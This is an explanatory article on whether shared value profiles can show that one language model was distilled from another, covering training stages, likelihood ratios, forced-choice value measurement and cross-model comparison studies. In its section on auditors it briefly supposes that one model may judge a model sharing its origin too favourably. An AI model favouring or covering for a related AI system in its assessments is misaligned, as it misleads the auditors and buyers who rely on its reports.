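# Can shared values show that one AI model was trained on another?

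## Why two models might share values

A large language model is a program that writes text, and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba offer these models as assistants. When an assistant is asked whether a country should put economic growth ahead of climate policy, its answer will often favour one side. Researchers call such leanings the model's values, meaning a pattern in its answers, without implying that it has an inner life. Assistants from different companies often have similar values, which raises the question of whether one company trained its model on text that another company's model wrote.

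Two assistants from different companies can rank values identically without one having been copied from the other. For example, both might put honesty first, followed by avoiding harm, fairness, personal freedom and tradition. Five values can be ranked in 120 ways, so the chance of a match would be 1 in 120 if every order were equally likely. But nobody should expect that of commercial assistants, and if most of them put honesty first and tradition last, any two will agree fairly often. "Copied" is also vague, since a developer can use a rival's model, its answers, or a dataset that the rival also used. Judging a match therefore requires some knowledge of how models get their values.

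### How a model acquires values

Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer collects a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts the next word well. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine the model's output. The result is a base model, which can continue a newspaper editorial or a forum argument with whatever opinions suit the document but does not yet behave like an assistant.

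Post-training is everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs requests with good answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Preference optimisation usually follows. It uses a preference dataset, in which each request has two answers and a mark for the better one. Some developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these marks, and then apply reinforcement learning. The assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty limits how far the assistant moves from its starting point. Other developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. Reinforcement learning can also reward other things, such as a correct result in mathematics.

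Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked models' values through these later stages. They asked models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, at many points during training. OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing, and a model's value on a topic was the average probability of each stance across that topic's questions. The team fine-tuned the same base models, from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, separately on two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and Alpaca contains machine-written instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised a small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of that change happened in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the same base model's probability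 of a neutral answer by only 1 point and of a supportive answer by 15 points.

Preference optimisation generally changed the models' values less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard preference datasets, in which the better and worse answers tend to express nearly the same values, so a method that learns from the contrast between them has little to learn from. When they built a dataset with a deliberate contrast in values, the models' values did change. Even with standard data, two of the three algorithms they compared made answers on climate change 20 and 27 points more supportive. Their experiments leave out pretraining, so they can't establish how much the web text had already determined the models' values.

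### Learning from another model's output

The neutrality that models learned from WildChat probably came from GPT-3.5, which tended to give cautious, neutral answers. Anyone who fine-tunes on WildChat is therefore training on the output of another company's model, perhaps without thinking of it that way.

Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is usually called distillation. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the common form in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. A developer sends the teacher a list of prompts, records its answers, and fine-tunes a base student model on the pairs of prompts and answers. The developer needs access only to the teacher's answers, not its weights. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Even the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), in a joint advisory that accuses Chinese companies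 of distilling American models on a huge scale, call the technique itself "legitimate and useful". The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use.

Synthetic data is a broader category that includes any training text written by a model, such as invented mathematics problems or cleaned-up web pages. It has no clear boundary with distillation. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) reserves "distillation" for training meant to mimic the source model, but notes that a teacher's text often enters training without anyone calling it distillation. For a question about origins, it is more practical to count any training on another model's outputs as distillation, because an investigator who has only the student model cannot see what its developer intended.

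Models also help make preference data by writing the competing answers and often picking the winner. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) describe how training once used web text followed by examples and judgements from human annotators, whereas models now generate, rewrite, filter and grade much of the material. Using a tool that traces dependencies between models through public documents, the researchers found 1,060 behind four model releases, in chains of up to eight steps. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B both generated answers for the preference data and served as a judge during reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 could have picked up Qwen's leanings at either stage.

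### Five explanations for a match

Call the two assistants in the opening case A and B. Five explanations compete to account for their agreement.

The two models may share weights. B's developer may have downloaded A and trained it further, or both developers may have started from the same published base model. Hong and colleagues cite earlier research in which models adapted this way kept their parent's social biases and security flaws.

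Two models might share values because one was trained on the other's outputs, which is called distillation. The shared values cannot show which model was the teacher, because resemblance is the same in both directions. A third model may also have taught both, in which case neither was trained on the other's outputs.

Both developers may have used the same preference dataset or reward model. Many such resources are public, and a developer can use them without prompting a competitor's assistant. This explanation calls for some caution, because Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data often changed models' values only slightly. Their findings suggest that a shared set of fine-tuning examples could matter more.

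Two models may also share values because they were pretrained on similar text. Developers draw on much the same web, which now contains a lot of AI-written text. Anthropic found that Claude 4 was repeating falsehoods generated by Claude 3. According to Hong and colleagues, the company traced them to Claude 3 text that it had unintentionally scraped from the web. Both models were Anthropic's, but the same accident could happen between companies, because anyone can post any assistant's answers online.

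Finally, the developers may have separately chosen the same norms. A company that sells an assistant to the general public has commercial and legal reasons to make it truthful, to stop it from helping with weapons, and to keep it out of party politics. Two companies can adopt these norms independently and test their products until both comply.

All of these explanations can apply to the same pair of models. Hong and colleagues recorded 2,778 dependencies behind 15 model families and found OpenAI artefacts in the ancestry of many of those families. Such shared ancestry made it hard for Rawat and colleagues to find pairs of models that were certainly unrelated. They mainly used models from different American companies, reasoning that legal constraints limit distillation between them. They also added Qwen models, but acknowledged that earlier distillation was harder to rule out for these.

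The list includes two kinds of lineage. Weight lineage comes from copying a model's parameters and training them further. Data lineage comes from training on a model's outputs, or on a dataset that another model also used. A model can have weight lineage from one company's model and data lineage from another's. For example, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, made its DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models by taking the weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math and fine-tuning them on text from its own DeepSeek-R1. Signs of data lineage can remain after further training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports R1's signature in two of these models and in all twelve later models that other teams built on them.

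Different kinds of descent require different tests. Comparing parameters can reveal a copied model, but it may miss a student that started from different weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) distinguishes weight-based fingerprints from tests for particular training data and from tests of a particular teacher and student. All of these methods may miss some influences. According to Adhikesaven and colleagues, a model that only filtered the training data or judged answers leaves little or no trace in the trained model's parameters, and outsiders may never discover its role unless someone discloses it.

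### How much a match is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the finding if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds held beforehand by this ratio gives the odds afterwards:

odds after = odds before × P(finding | distillation) / P(finding | rival)

Suppose that 90% of A's students show some trait, and so do 80% of models unrelated to A. Finding the trait in B multiplies the odds of distillation by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, so an investigator's initial suspicion of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should rise to about 11%. Suppose a second trait appears in only 30% of students but in 1% of unrelated models. Finding it multiplies the odds by 30, which raises the same 10% suspicion to about 77%. The second trait is far better evidence, even though most students lack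 it, because very few unrelated models have it. Its absence is only weak evidence that B was not distilled from A, since not finding it multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.71.

The accuser in the opening case counted the possible orders and concluded that two unrelated models had a 1 in 120 chance of matching. The accuser should have estimated that chance by checking how often unrelated models match.

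Comparing more values adds limited evidence because values are rarely independent. One set of fine-tuning examples can shift many of them at once, so ten agreements may be little more evidence than one. Even if ten traits were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, together they would multiply the odds by about 3.2.

The ratio also depends on which rival explanation distillation is compared with. If the rare trait comes from a preference dataset that A's developer used, and 30% of all models trained on that dataset show it, the ratio is still 30 when the rival explanation is that A and B are unrelated. It falls to 0.30/0.30, or 1, when the rival explanation is that both models were trained on the dataset. The shared trait then gives no evidence for distillation over shared data.

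A shared trait can be strong evidence that one model was trained on another when someone designs the trait for that purpose. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words, by adding it to one model's output and fine-tuning a second model on the result. The detector flagged 79.2% of this student's texts, but only 1.4% of the texts from a control student trained on the same teacher's unmarked output. A single text was therefore about 57 times as likely to be flagged if it came from the student trained on watermarked output. The watermark works so well because other models have no reason to show it. Developers choose values they hope most users will find acceptable, so unrelated models may well share them, and shared values tend to be weaker evidence that one model was trained on another.

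### Who needs a verdict

A developer who suspects that a competitor has distilled its model can close accounts, tighten access or go to court. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise American companies to share information about suspicious activity and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers. Developers have reason to investigate their own models too. The makers of Olmo 3 avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the licence, but Hong and colleagues found an indirect link. Llama 3.1 had rewritten problems in one dataset, and prompts from that dataset went into a second one used to fine-tune Olmo 3. A developer who learns of such a link can replace the data or seek permission.

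A government that decides one model was trained on another may punish those responsible. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in April, would have officials determine which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. A House committee advanced it on April 22. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would also create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The bill defines these attacks in terms of unauthorised querying, and it allows officials to infer the purpose of the queries from evidence such as their volume and timing, the coordinated use of many accounts, and a correlation with another model's development schedule. Its examples do not include resemblance between the finished models. Even proof of distillation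 would not settle the legal question, because the bill exempts training that the owner permits.

A false accusation would do serious harm. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the bill but wants a public summary of the evidence behind each listing, partly because the list could harm wrongly named organisations. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), as of October 2026 no company had been placed for distillation on the US Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of restricted foreign parties.

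Buyers can act on weaker evidence, since declining a product or asking the seller for documents punishes nobody. But they may learn nothing about a model's origin from the product's name. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A buyer who knew which model it was adapted from could check the licence, test for that model's known faults, or choose another supplier.

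Auditors, who examine models on behalf of others, would use a verdict on whether one model was trained on another to decide what else to test. If the teacher model has a flaw, they have reason to look for the same flaw in the student. They also have reason to doubt one model's favourable assessment of another when the two share an origin. A court would want to know which model was the teacher, but an auditor with this doubt does not need to, because two students of the same third model raise the same concern.

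## Measuring a model's values

Before comparing assistants A and B, an investigator has to turn each one's answers into a value profile, a list of numbers showing how strongly a model favours each of a fixed set of values or outcomes. The quickest way is to ask the model to rate its own values on a scale, but such ratings tend to change with the wording of the request. Many recent studies instead give the model a long series of choices between two options and calculate the profile from its answers.

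### From choices to scores

The investigator first chooses a list of items, which can be abstract values such as honesty or concrete outcomes such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Every model should be tested on the same list, chosen before the investigator sees any answers, so that items aren't kept because two models happen to agree on them. Long lists require many queries because a list of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) profiled one model on 144 scenarios, which form 10,296 pairs. Repeating each pair ten times took 102,960 queries.

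The investigator turns each pair into a forced choice, a question with two options that the model must answer with a single letter. Models sometimes favour an option because of its position, so the investigator swaps the order in half of the questions. Repeating questions is useful because a model's output is partly random. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, so repeating an identical question adds little information.

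Suppose the investigator asks A about three values, putting each pair to it 40 times, 20 in each order:

| Pair | Choices | Share for the first value |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty or freedom | 30 to 10 | 75% |
| Freedom or tradition | 30 to 10 | 75% |
| Honesty or tradition | 36 to 4 | 90% |

The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams, gives each item i a score u(i) and assumes that

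P(i chosen over j) = exp(u(i)) / (exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j)))

The difference between two scores is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds. Honesty beat freedom by 3 to 1, so its score is higher by ln 3, or 1.10, and freedom's score exceeds tradition's by the same amount. Honesty should then beat tradition by 9 to 1, and it did. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the differences between scores matter. The investigator therefore has to fix the scale, for instance by making the scores sum to zero. A's profile is then honesty 1.10, freedom 0 and tradition −1.10.

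Scores rarely fit real counts exactly. If honesty had beaten tradition by only 30 to 10, no set of scores would reproduce all three results, and the investigator would use the scores that make the observed counts most probable. These are 0.76 for honesty, 0 for freedom and −0.76 for tradition, which predict that honesty would win about 27 times against freedom and 33 against tradition, instead of the actual 30 in each case. The fit is worse when preferences form a cycle. If honesty beat freedom, freedom beat tradition and tradition beat honesty, all by 30 to 10, the fitted scores would all be zero, the same as for a model with no preferences. An investigator should therefore check how well the scores reproduce the choices before using them.

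The main alternative is the Thurstone model, which *How AI Systems Think About Education* and *Utility Engineering* (2025) both use. It treats the appeal of each item as varying from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and assumes that the model picks whichever item appeals more at that moment:

P(i chosen over j) = Φ((μ(i) − μ(j)) / √(σ(i)² + σ(j)²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the means into a probability. If the spreads are equal, two successive 75% preferences imply a 91% preference for honesty over tradition, compared with 90% under Bradley–Terry, so the choice of formula hardly matters in this example. Letting the spreads differ helps when a model's choices are consistent for some items and erratic for others. The two formulas put scores on different scales, so the investigator must use the same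 one for both assistants.

### Choosing an instrument

Psychologists usually measure values with questionnaires. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) gave six models a standard questionnaire with 57 short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to look after those close to them. The model rates from 1 to 6 how much each person resembles it. The questionnaire covers 19 values, with three descriptions for each. The values come from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and his categories, such as benevolence, security and power, recur throughout this research. With plain instructions, the models gave inconsistent answers to descriptions of the same value. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first and caring for close people 18th, whereas human respondents typically rank obeying rules 16th and caring for close people first.

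Questionnaire scores also depend more on wording than decisions about concrete scenarios do. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% across five versions of the instructions, while decisions varied by only 2.5%. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *VALUEFLOW* when they used models to judge texts. The models' ratings of how strongly a text supported a value flipped between support and opposition 48% of the time, compared with 29% when the models ranked texts against one another.

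Forced-choice questions avoid the rating scale, and a program can score the answers without interpreting prose, but the questions are artificial. *Mind the Gap* (2026) warns that offering only two options makes answers highly sensitive to framing. It also cites earlier research in which models favoured "personal" values more and "protective" values less when they could answer freely. Realistic dilemmas are closer to how people use assistants, but another model usually has to label the value each reply expresses.

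The way a model's values are measured can change the resulting profile considerably. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) presented the same 5,144 situations to models as ratings, forced choices and open questions. Across 17 model set-ups, the typical correlation between a model's value rankings was 0.73 for ratings and choices, 0.50 for choices and free answers, and 0.43 for ratings and free answers. The lower correlations for free answers may partly reflect a real gap between the values a model states and those it acts on, but some of the difference comes from scoring. Two of the study's automatic scorers gave the same leading value for only 31% of free answers, partly because one recorded whether an answer involved a value and the other whether it supported or opposed it. Comparing one model's questionnaire results with another's answers to dilemmas would therefore be close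 to meaningless.

A learned embedding represents a model's values as a long list of numbers instead of scores on named values. A neural network computes these numbers from text, placing similar texts close together. Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one called UniVaR in *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*. They wrote 4,296 questions about 87 human values, paraphrased each four times, and collected about a million answers in 25 languages. They translated everything into English to remove obvious traces of the original language. They then trained the network to place two sets of answers close together if they came from the same model in the same language, and far apart otherwise. They used eight of their 15 models for training data and the other seven to test whether the method worked on new models.

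Given a new question and answer, UniVaR identified the right combination of model and language about 20% of the time. Guessing among the 127 combinations would be right less than 1% of the time, and ordinary text embeddings reached at most about 4%. On questions unrelated to values, such as programming requests, UniVaR's accuracy fell to about 2.6%, which suggests that it isn't mainly recognising a model's prose style.

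UniVaR is awkward for tracing a model's origin, however, because answers in the same language from different models cluster together. Much of what it picks up is the culture that goes with a language, so two companies' assistants could look similar because the investigator questioned both in Chinese. The individual numbers in the embedding are also unlabeled, so an investigator who finds a match can't easily tell which values produced it. Kim and colleagues have since built an embedding that follows established theories of value more closely than UniVaR, but they designed it for measuring and steering values and did not test it on lineage.

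### The LessWrong value rankings

A study on the forum LessWrong ranks far more values than any questionnaire covers. Its author, who signs as Tim, used other researchers' dataset of replies from various models to 43,960 questions. Each question brings two values into conflict, drawn from 3,302 that Claude had expressed in real conversations. In one, a volunteer on a cold case asks how the police recover deleted files, which pits "legal justice" against "experience sharing". A grader scores the reply from 0 to 6 on each value. Tim treated every question as a contest between its two values and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each model, with an extra term because many questions were deliberately written to favour one value.

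To test the rankings, Tim fitted them on a random 90% of the questions, predicted the winners in the remaining 10%, and repeated this 50 times. Accuracy was 88.1% for xAI's Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for OpenAI's o4-mini. Guessing at random would give 50%. A model with low accuracy has a ranking that is a poor basis for comparison, because its priorities may change from question to question or it may have few strong priorities to find.

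Claude's and Grok's rankings were negatively correlated, so values near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. This result is fairly credible, because both models did well on the held-out questions and random error would pull a correlation towards zero, not below it. It also shows that a fine-grained profile can distinguish between assistants, even when both are sold as general-purpose products. The position of any single value is much less certain. With 3,302 values and two per question, each value appeared in only about 27 questions on average, so the score of an evenly matched value has a margin of error of at least 0.75 either way.

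Tim also tested 20 pairs of values in longer conversations, using Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic in which one model questions another and a grader scores the transcript. The rankings predicted better than chance which value a model would put first, especially where the scores were far apart. Grok-4's score for "dramatic craft" was 7.10 higher than its score for "narrative restraint", which implies that it would favour drama 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini the gap was 1.73, which implies 85%. The rankings predicted differences between models for only some pairs of models, which is a weakness for lineage work because it depends on comparing models.

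### What distorts a profile

Swapping the options doesn't always remove the effect of their order. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, gave nine models 18 dilemmas, 40 times each. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 chose the option labelled B every time, whichever option that was. Each option therefore won exactly half the time across both orders, and Opus appeared perfectly balanced. DeepSeek-V4-Flash stuck to one letter on all 18 dilemmas. Two models that each always choose one letter would have identical flat profiles, and a careless investigator would report a perfect match. The remedy is to report, beside each profile, the share of dilemmas on which the model's usual letter stays the same after the swap.

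The same experiments show that a model's answers depend heavily on how an investigator sets it up and accesses it. DeepSeek's share of locked dilemmas fell from 100% to 22% when Won and colleagues let it reason before answering. Opus's choice probabilities differed by an average of 31 percentage points between Anthropic's subscription program and its direct programming interface, and its preferred side changed on four of the 18 dilemmas. Such programs usually add a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. When the researchers added a generic system prompt, Opus's probabilities moved by 17 points and those of Sonnet, another Claude model, by 13. If an investigator tests A through an app and B through a programming interface, differences between their answers may come from the access route.

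The wording of a question also affects the preferences a model expresses, and the task around the question can matter more than its phrasing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order barely changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Exchange rates, meaning how many units of one outcome a model would trade for another, typically differed by a factor of about 2.5 between the most and least generous contexts. The stable preferences are mostly obvious ones that any two assistants are likely to share, such as preferring saved lives to money and money to debt. The finer preferences that might distinguish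 one company's model from another's change with context.

A value profile can mistake refusals for values. In the cold-case example, Claude declined to give technical guidance, and the grader gave its reply 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing, so the ranking counted the refusal as a win for legal justice. Forced choices have the same problem. In Won and colleagues' trials, Opus refused to pick a letter 10.3% of the time through the direct interface, but never with the generic system prompt. When it refused, it often objected that one letter would misrepresent a judgement that depended on the situation.

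How a researcher handles refusals affects the result. Won and colleagues drop them, while *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) counts each unusable answer as half a vote for each side. If A refuses 20 of 40 questions and otherwise chooses honesty over freedom by 18 to 2, dropping the refusals gives honesty 90%, a gap of 2.20 between the Bradley–Terry scores. Splitting them gives 70% and a gap of 0.85. Neither method is clearly right, but splitting refusals makes two models that refuse the same questions look alike on them whatever their values, which could be mistaken for a sign of shared preference data. Tim's results suggest that refusals depend on something other than a model's ranking of values, since rewriting borderline requests to appeal to values that a model ranked highly did not, overall, make the models refuse less.

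A model's values also change when someone asks it to play a character. Rozen and colleagues used this effect in a technique they call value anchoring, which adds an instruction such as "Answer as a person that is obeying all rules and laws". In Schwartz's theory, human values form a rough circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The models' answers departed from that pattern by 0.42 to 0.92 with plain instructions and by 0.10 to 0.23 with anchoring, where zero is a perfect fit. Anchoring raised the chosen value, raised its neighbours on the circle somewhat less, and lowered the values opposite.

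Anchors make a model's answers much more orderly, but that is not a reason to always use them. The order comes largely from the model's knowledge of how human values go together, and the same model can produce a different orderly profile for every anchor. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared intrinsic values, which a model expresses without special instructions, with prompted values, which it expresses because a system prompt tells it to. For each kind, the paper averaged the model's internal activity over answers that expressed a value, then subtracted the average over answers that did not. The intrinsic and prompted patterns overlapped, but each also had a part of its own. The part found only in the prompted patterns strengthened instruction-following even in unrelated tasks such as translation.

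A value profile taken while a model plays a character thus partly measures how well the model follows instructions, a skill that capable assistants share whatever their origin. To test for lineage, an investigator should compare models that have no assigned character and have either the same system prompt or none. Because Rozen and colleagues got such inconsistent results from plain questionnaires, forced choices or dilemmas seem better suited to this comparison.

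### Checks before comparing two profiles

A profile must first be repeatable. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, gave eight models forced choices between Schwartz's values, between types of evidence, and between sources of information, then repeated some of the questions three to four weeks later. Between 91.7% and 98.6% of the repeated choices were the same. Repeating questions after some weeks can also help detect whether a company has changed its model without changing the name.

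Repeatability alone is a weak test, because a model can answer one wording consistently and still answer a paraphrase differently. Lee also tested each conflict in five versions, with the model writing a new story for each, and found that all five choices agreed in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases. A single different choice breaks the agreement, so a model that made its usual choice 90% of the time, independently in each version, would agree across all five in 59% of cases. Even one deviation in ten is enough to obscure the small differences on which a comparison depends, so an investigator should build the profile from several wordings and contexts and report how much it varies between them.

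Finally, every score needs a margin of error. With 40 answers and a true share near 50%, the margin is about 16 percentage points either way, as Won and colleagues note. If A chose honesty over freedom in 75% of 40 trials and B did so in 60%, the margin on the difference would be about 20 points, and the two could easily have the same preference. Halving a margin takes four times as many answers. More answers to the same questions don't show whether other questions would have given a different result. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore use the bootstrap. They draw whole situations at random from their collection, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the result 10,000 times to see how much it varies. They treat unusable answers as missing, and report a finding as general only if at least 80% of the answers in every set of questions are usable.

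These checks also give a baseline for comparing A with B. If two profiles of A, made with different wording, correlate at only 0.65, then a correlation of 0.6 between A and B is nearly as high as the method can produce. If A's two profiles correlate at 0.95, a correlation of 0.6 between A and B means that the models differ substantially.

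## How alike unrelated models already are

The more closely unrelated models match, the weaker a match between A's and B's profiles is as evidence that one was trained on the other. Studies that compare many models suggest that their profiles often correlate strongly, although the correlation depends heavily on the questions.

### Similarity rises with capability

*Utility Engineering*, which the Center for AI Safety and university researchers published in February 2025, compared 23 models. The team wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two events it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. Because 500 events form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm chose the pairs whose answers would be most informative. The team then fitted Thurstone scores to each model's answers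 and compared the resulting lists.

More capable models, as measured by a general-knowledge exam called MMLU, had more similar scores, even when they came from different companies. The team suspects that pretraining on overlapping data causes this trend, just as models' factual knowledge becomes more alike as they grow. This is a hypothesis, because the team compared finished assistants and did not vary their pretraining data.

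Part of the trend may come from measurement error, which lowers correlations according to this formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same model. Two models with identical preferences would correlate at only 0.5 if each had a reliability of 0.5. The small models in the study answered less consistently, and their choices formed cycles more often, so their values may have been more alike than they looked. Either way, an investigator comparing two capable assistants should expect high similarity.

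The same questions can produce very different profiles. When the researchers told a model to answer as various American politicians, its profiles for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, but those for Sanders and Donald Trump at only 0.13. On 150 American policy proposals, the assistants' answers clustered together, while the simulated politicians' answers spread out.

The main criticism of the method is that it relies on forced choices. The team used such choices to calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same 11 countries on two answer scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option for every pair of countries.

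An appendix to *Utility Engineering* addresses a related objection, that some models keep choosing the same letter whichever option it labels, as some did in Won and colleagues' trials. The team interprets this as expressing indifference, and found that scores fitted to answers averaged over both orders predicted other choices better. But this doesn't fully explain the result for countries, since *Randomness, Not Representation* also asked about each pair in both orders and still found a hierarchy on the four-point scale. GPT-4o's leanings seem repeatable, but weak enough to disappear when it can decline to choose.

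The team's method of calculating exchange rates can make a weak preference look strong. They assume that the score for saving N lives in a country is a × ln(N) + b, and estimate a and b for each country from the model's choices. Suppose a is 0.2 for both countries and b is 0.46 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same score as e^(0.46/0.2), or about ten, American lives. Yet if both scores have a standard deviation of 1, the Thurstone formula implies that the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only 63% of the time.

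These objections matter less for a study of lineage than for predicting what a model would do in an emergency. A weak leaning that no developer chose could be good evidence of common descent if it is repeatable and unrelated models lack it. The team found that the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed similar across seven languages, different wordings and different option labels. However, the earlier comparison of news articles, Reddit posts and other contexts showed that exchange rates are more fragile than the overall ranking.

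### Ten models and 3,000 dilemmas

*Knowing But Not Doing*, from January 2026, found even closer agreement on more realistic questions. The researchers collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 each wrote ten possible actions for every request, one for each of ten values in Schwartz's theory. The researchers arranged each request's 20 actions into five questions with four options each, making 15,000 questions. A model's profile was the share of its choices that went to each value.

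Five American and five Chinese models answered, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. All 45 pairs had correlations between 0.99 and 1.00. On this test, a correlation of 0.99 between A and B would have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it would not be evidence of distillation.

Some of the ten models may be related. But the American models matched one another as closely as they matched the Chinese ones, and distillation between American companies is less likely. Similarity this high can also arise without distillation, since the average profile of 47 people who answered a sample of the questions correlated at 0.99 with the models' average.

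A more likely explanation is that some of the actions were better advice than others. In one dilemma, a parent learns that their son's father plans to introduce the boy to a new partner without the discussion they had agreed on. The parent can insist on being consulted in future, propose a meeting to clarify the agreement, focus on the child's enjoyment, or remind the father of family traditions. People with quite different values might all recommend the meeting. If the actions written for tradition are often awkward, every sensible adviser will score low on tradition.

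Two models can also have the same profile but disagree about individual dilemmas. If model A chooses benevolence in one dilemma and security in another, while model B does the reverse, their totals are identical. So a correlation of 0.99 between ten totals doesn't mean that two models gave the same advice 99% of the time. Comparing answers question by question could reveal more about lineage, but the investigator would still need to know how often unrelated models agree.

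The researchers contrast the models' uniformity with the variety among individual people, whose profiles had correlations from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that variety is noise. Each person answered about 107 questions, so the margin of error on a value could reach 15 percentage points, and people who saw a question again repeated their earlier choice only 69.4% of the time. Most of the models gave 75,000 answers each, because the team asked every question in five wordings.

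The same models also completed a 40-item questionnaire about their values. Every pair of models without Gemini had a correlation above 0.85, while Gemini's average correlation with the others was 0.70. But the models' questionnaire scores had an average correlation of only 0.32 with their choices in the dilemmas, compared with 0.41 for people. On these measures, a typical model's questionnaire scores were much more similar to its competitors' scores than to its own choices in the dilemmas.

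Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) also found in *Growth First, Care Second?* that unrelated models rank values alike. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit and sorted the options into four broad values. All three models chose "Benevolence & Connection" least often and "Exploration & Growth" significantly more often. By contrast, benevolence was among the models' top priorities in the *Knowing But Not Doing* questionnaire, although the two categories aren't identical.

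### Where the likeness begins

Distillation usually happens during post-training, so it is a poor explanation for similarities already present in base models. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) investigated how assistants acquire a related tendency to give the same few answers to open-ended questions. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 prompts from four models in the Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 families, after each stage of post-training. A model's answers to the same prompt were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, the first stage. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning made them only slightly more similar.

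To test whether fine-tuning had created this sameness, the researchers trained a Llama base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the five test topics. The fine-tuned model still used certain images most often for most of these topics. They then added one metaphor per topic and trained again. The added image appeared in 48% to 92% of the model's answers if it was already the most common one, but in 1% to 12% if it was the sixth most common. The model had not used images of food before, and adding them to the training did not make it start.

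Base models tended to use similar metaphors when the researchers began the prompt with a phrase typical of an assistant, such as "Sure! Happy to help." Llama, OLMo and Qwen base models all most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. However, Llama most often compared time to a river, while the other two most often compared it to a thief, and the most common metaphor for nostalgia was different in all three.

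These results make pretraining a credible source of the likeness, but they concern metaphors rather than values, and the fine-tuning dataset was tiny. An implausible metaphor for time took hold when the researchers repeated it five to seven times in the data. Distillation can use many thousands of a teacher's answers, so a student might still pick up a habit that one example can't instil. Pretraining also isn't entirely independent of other assistants. The Qwen base model needed less prompting than the others to settle on its favourites, and Fortier and colleagues suggest this could be because its pretraining data contained more assistant-style text.

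*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about moral concepts from inside seven base models and the seven assistants made from them, covering the Llama, Mistral and two Qwen families. The researchers used a psychological theory that divides morality into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they subtracted averages, much as Han and colleagues did for values, to find a direction in the model's internal activity that should correspond to it.

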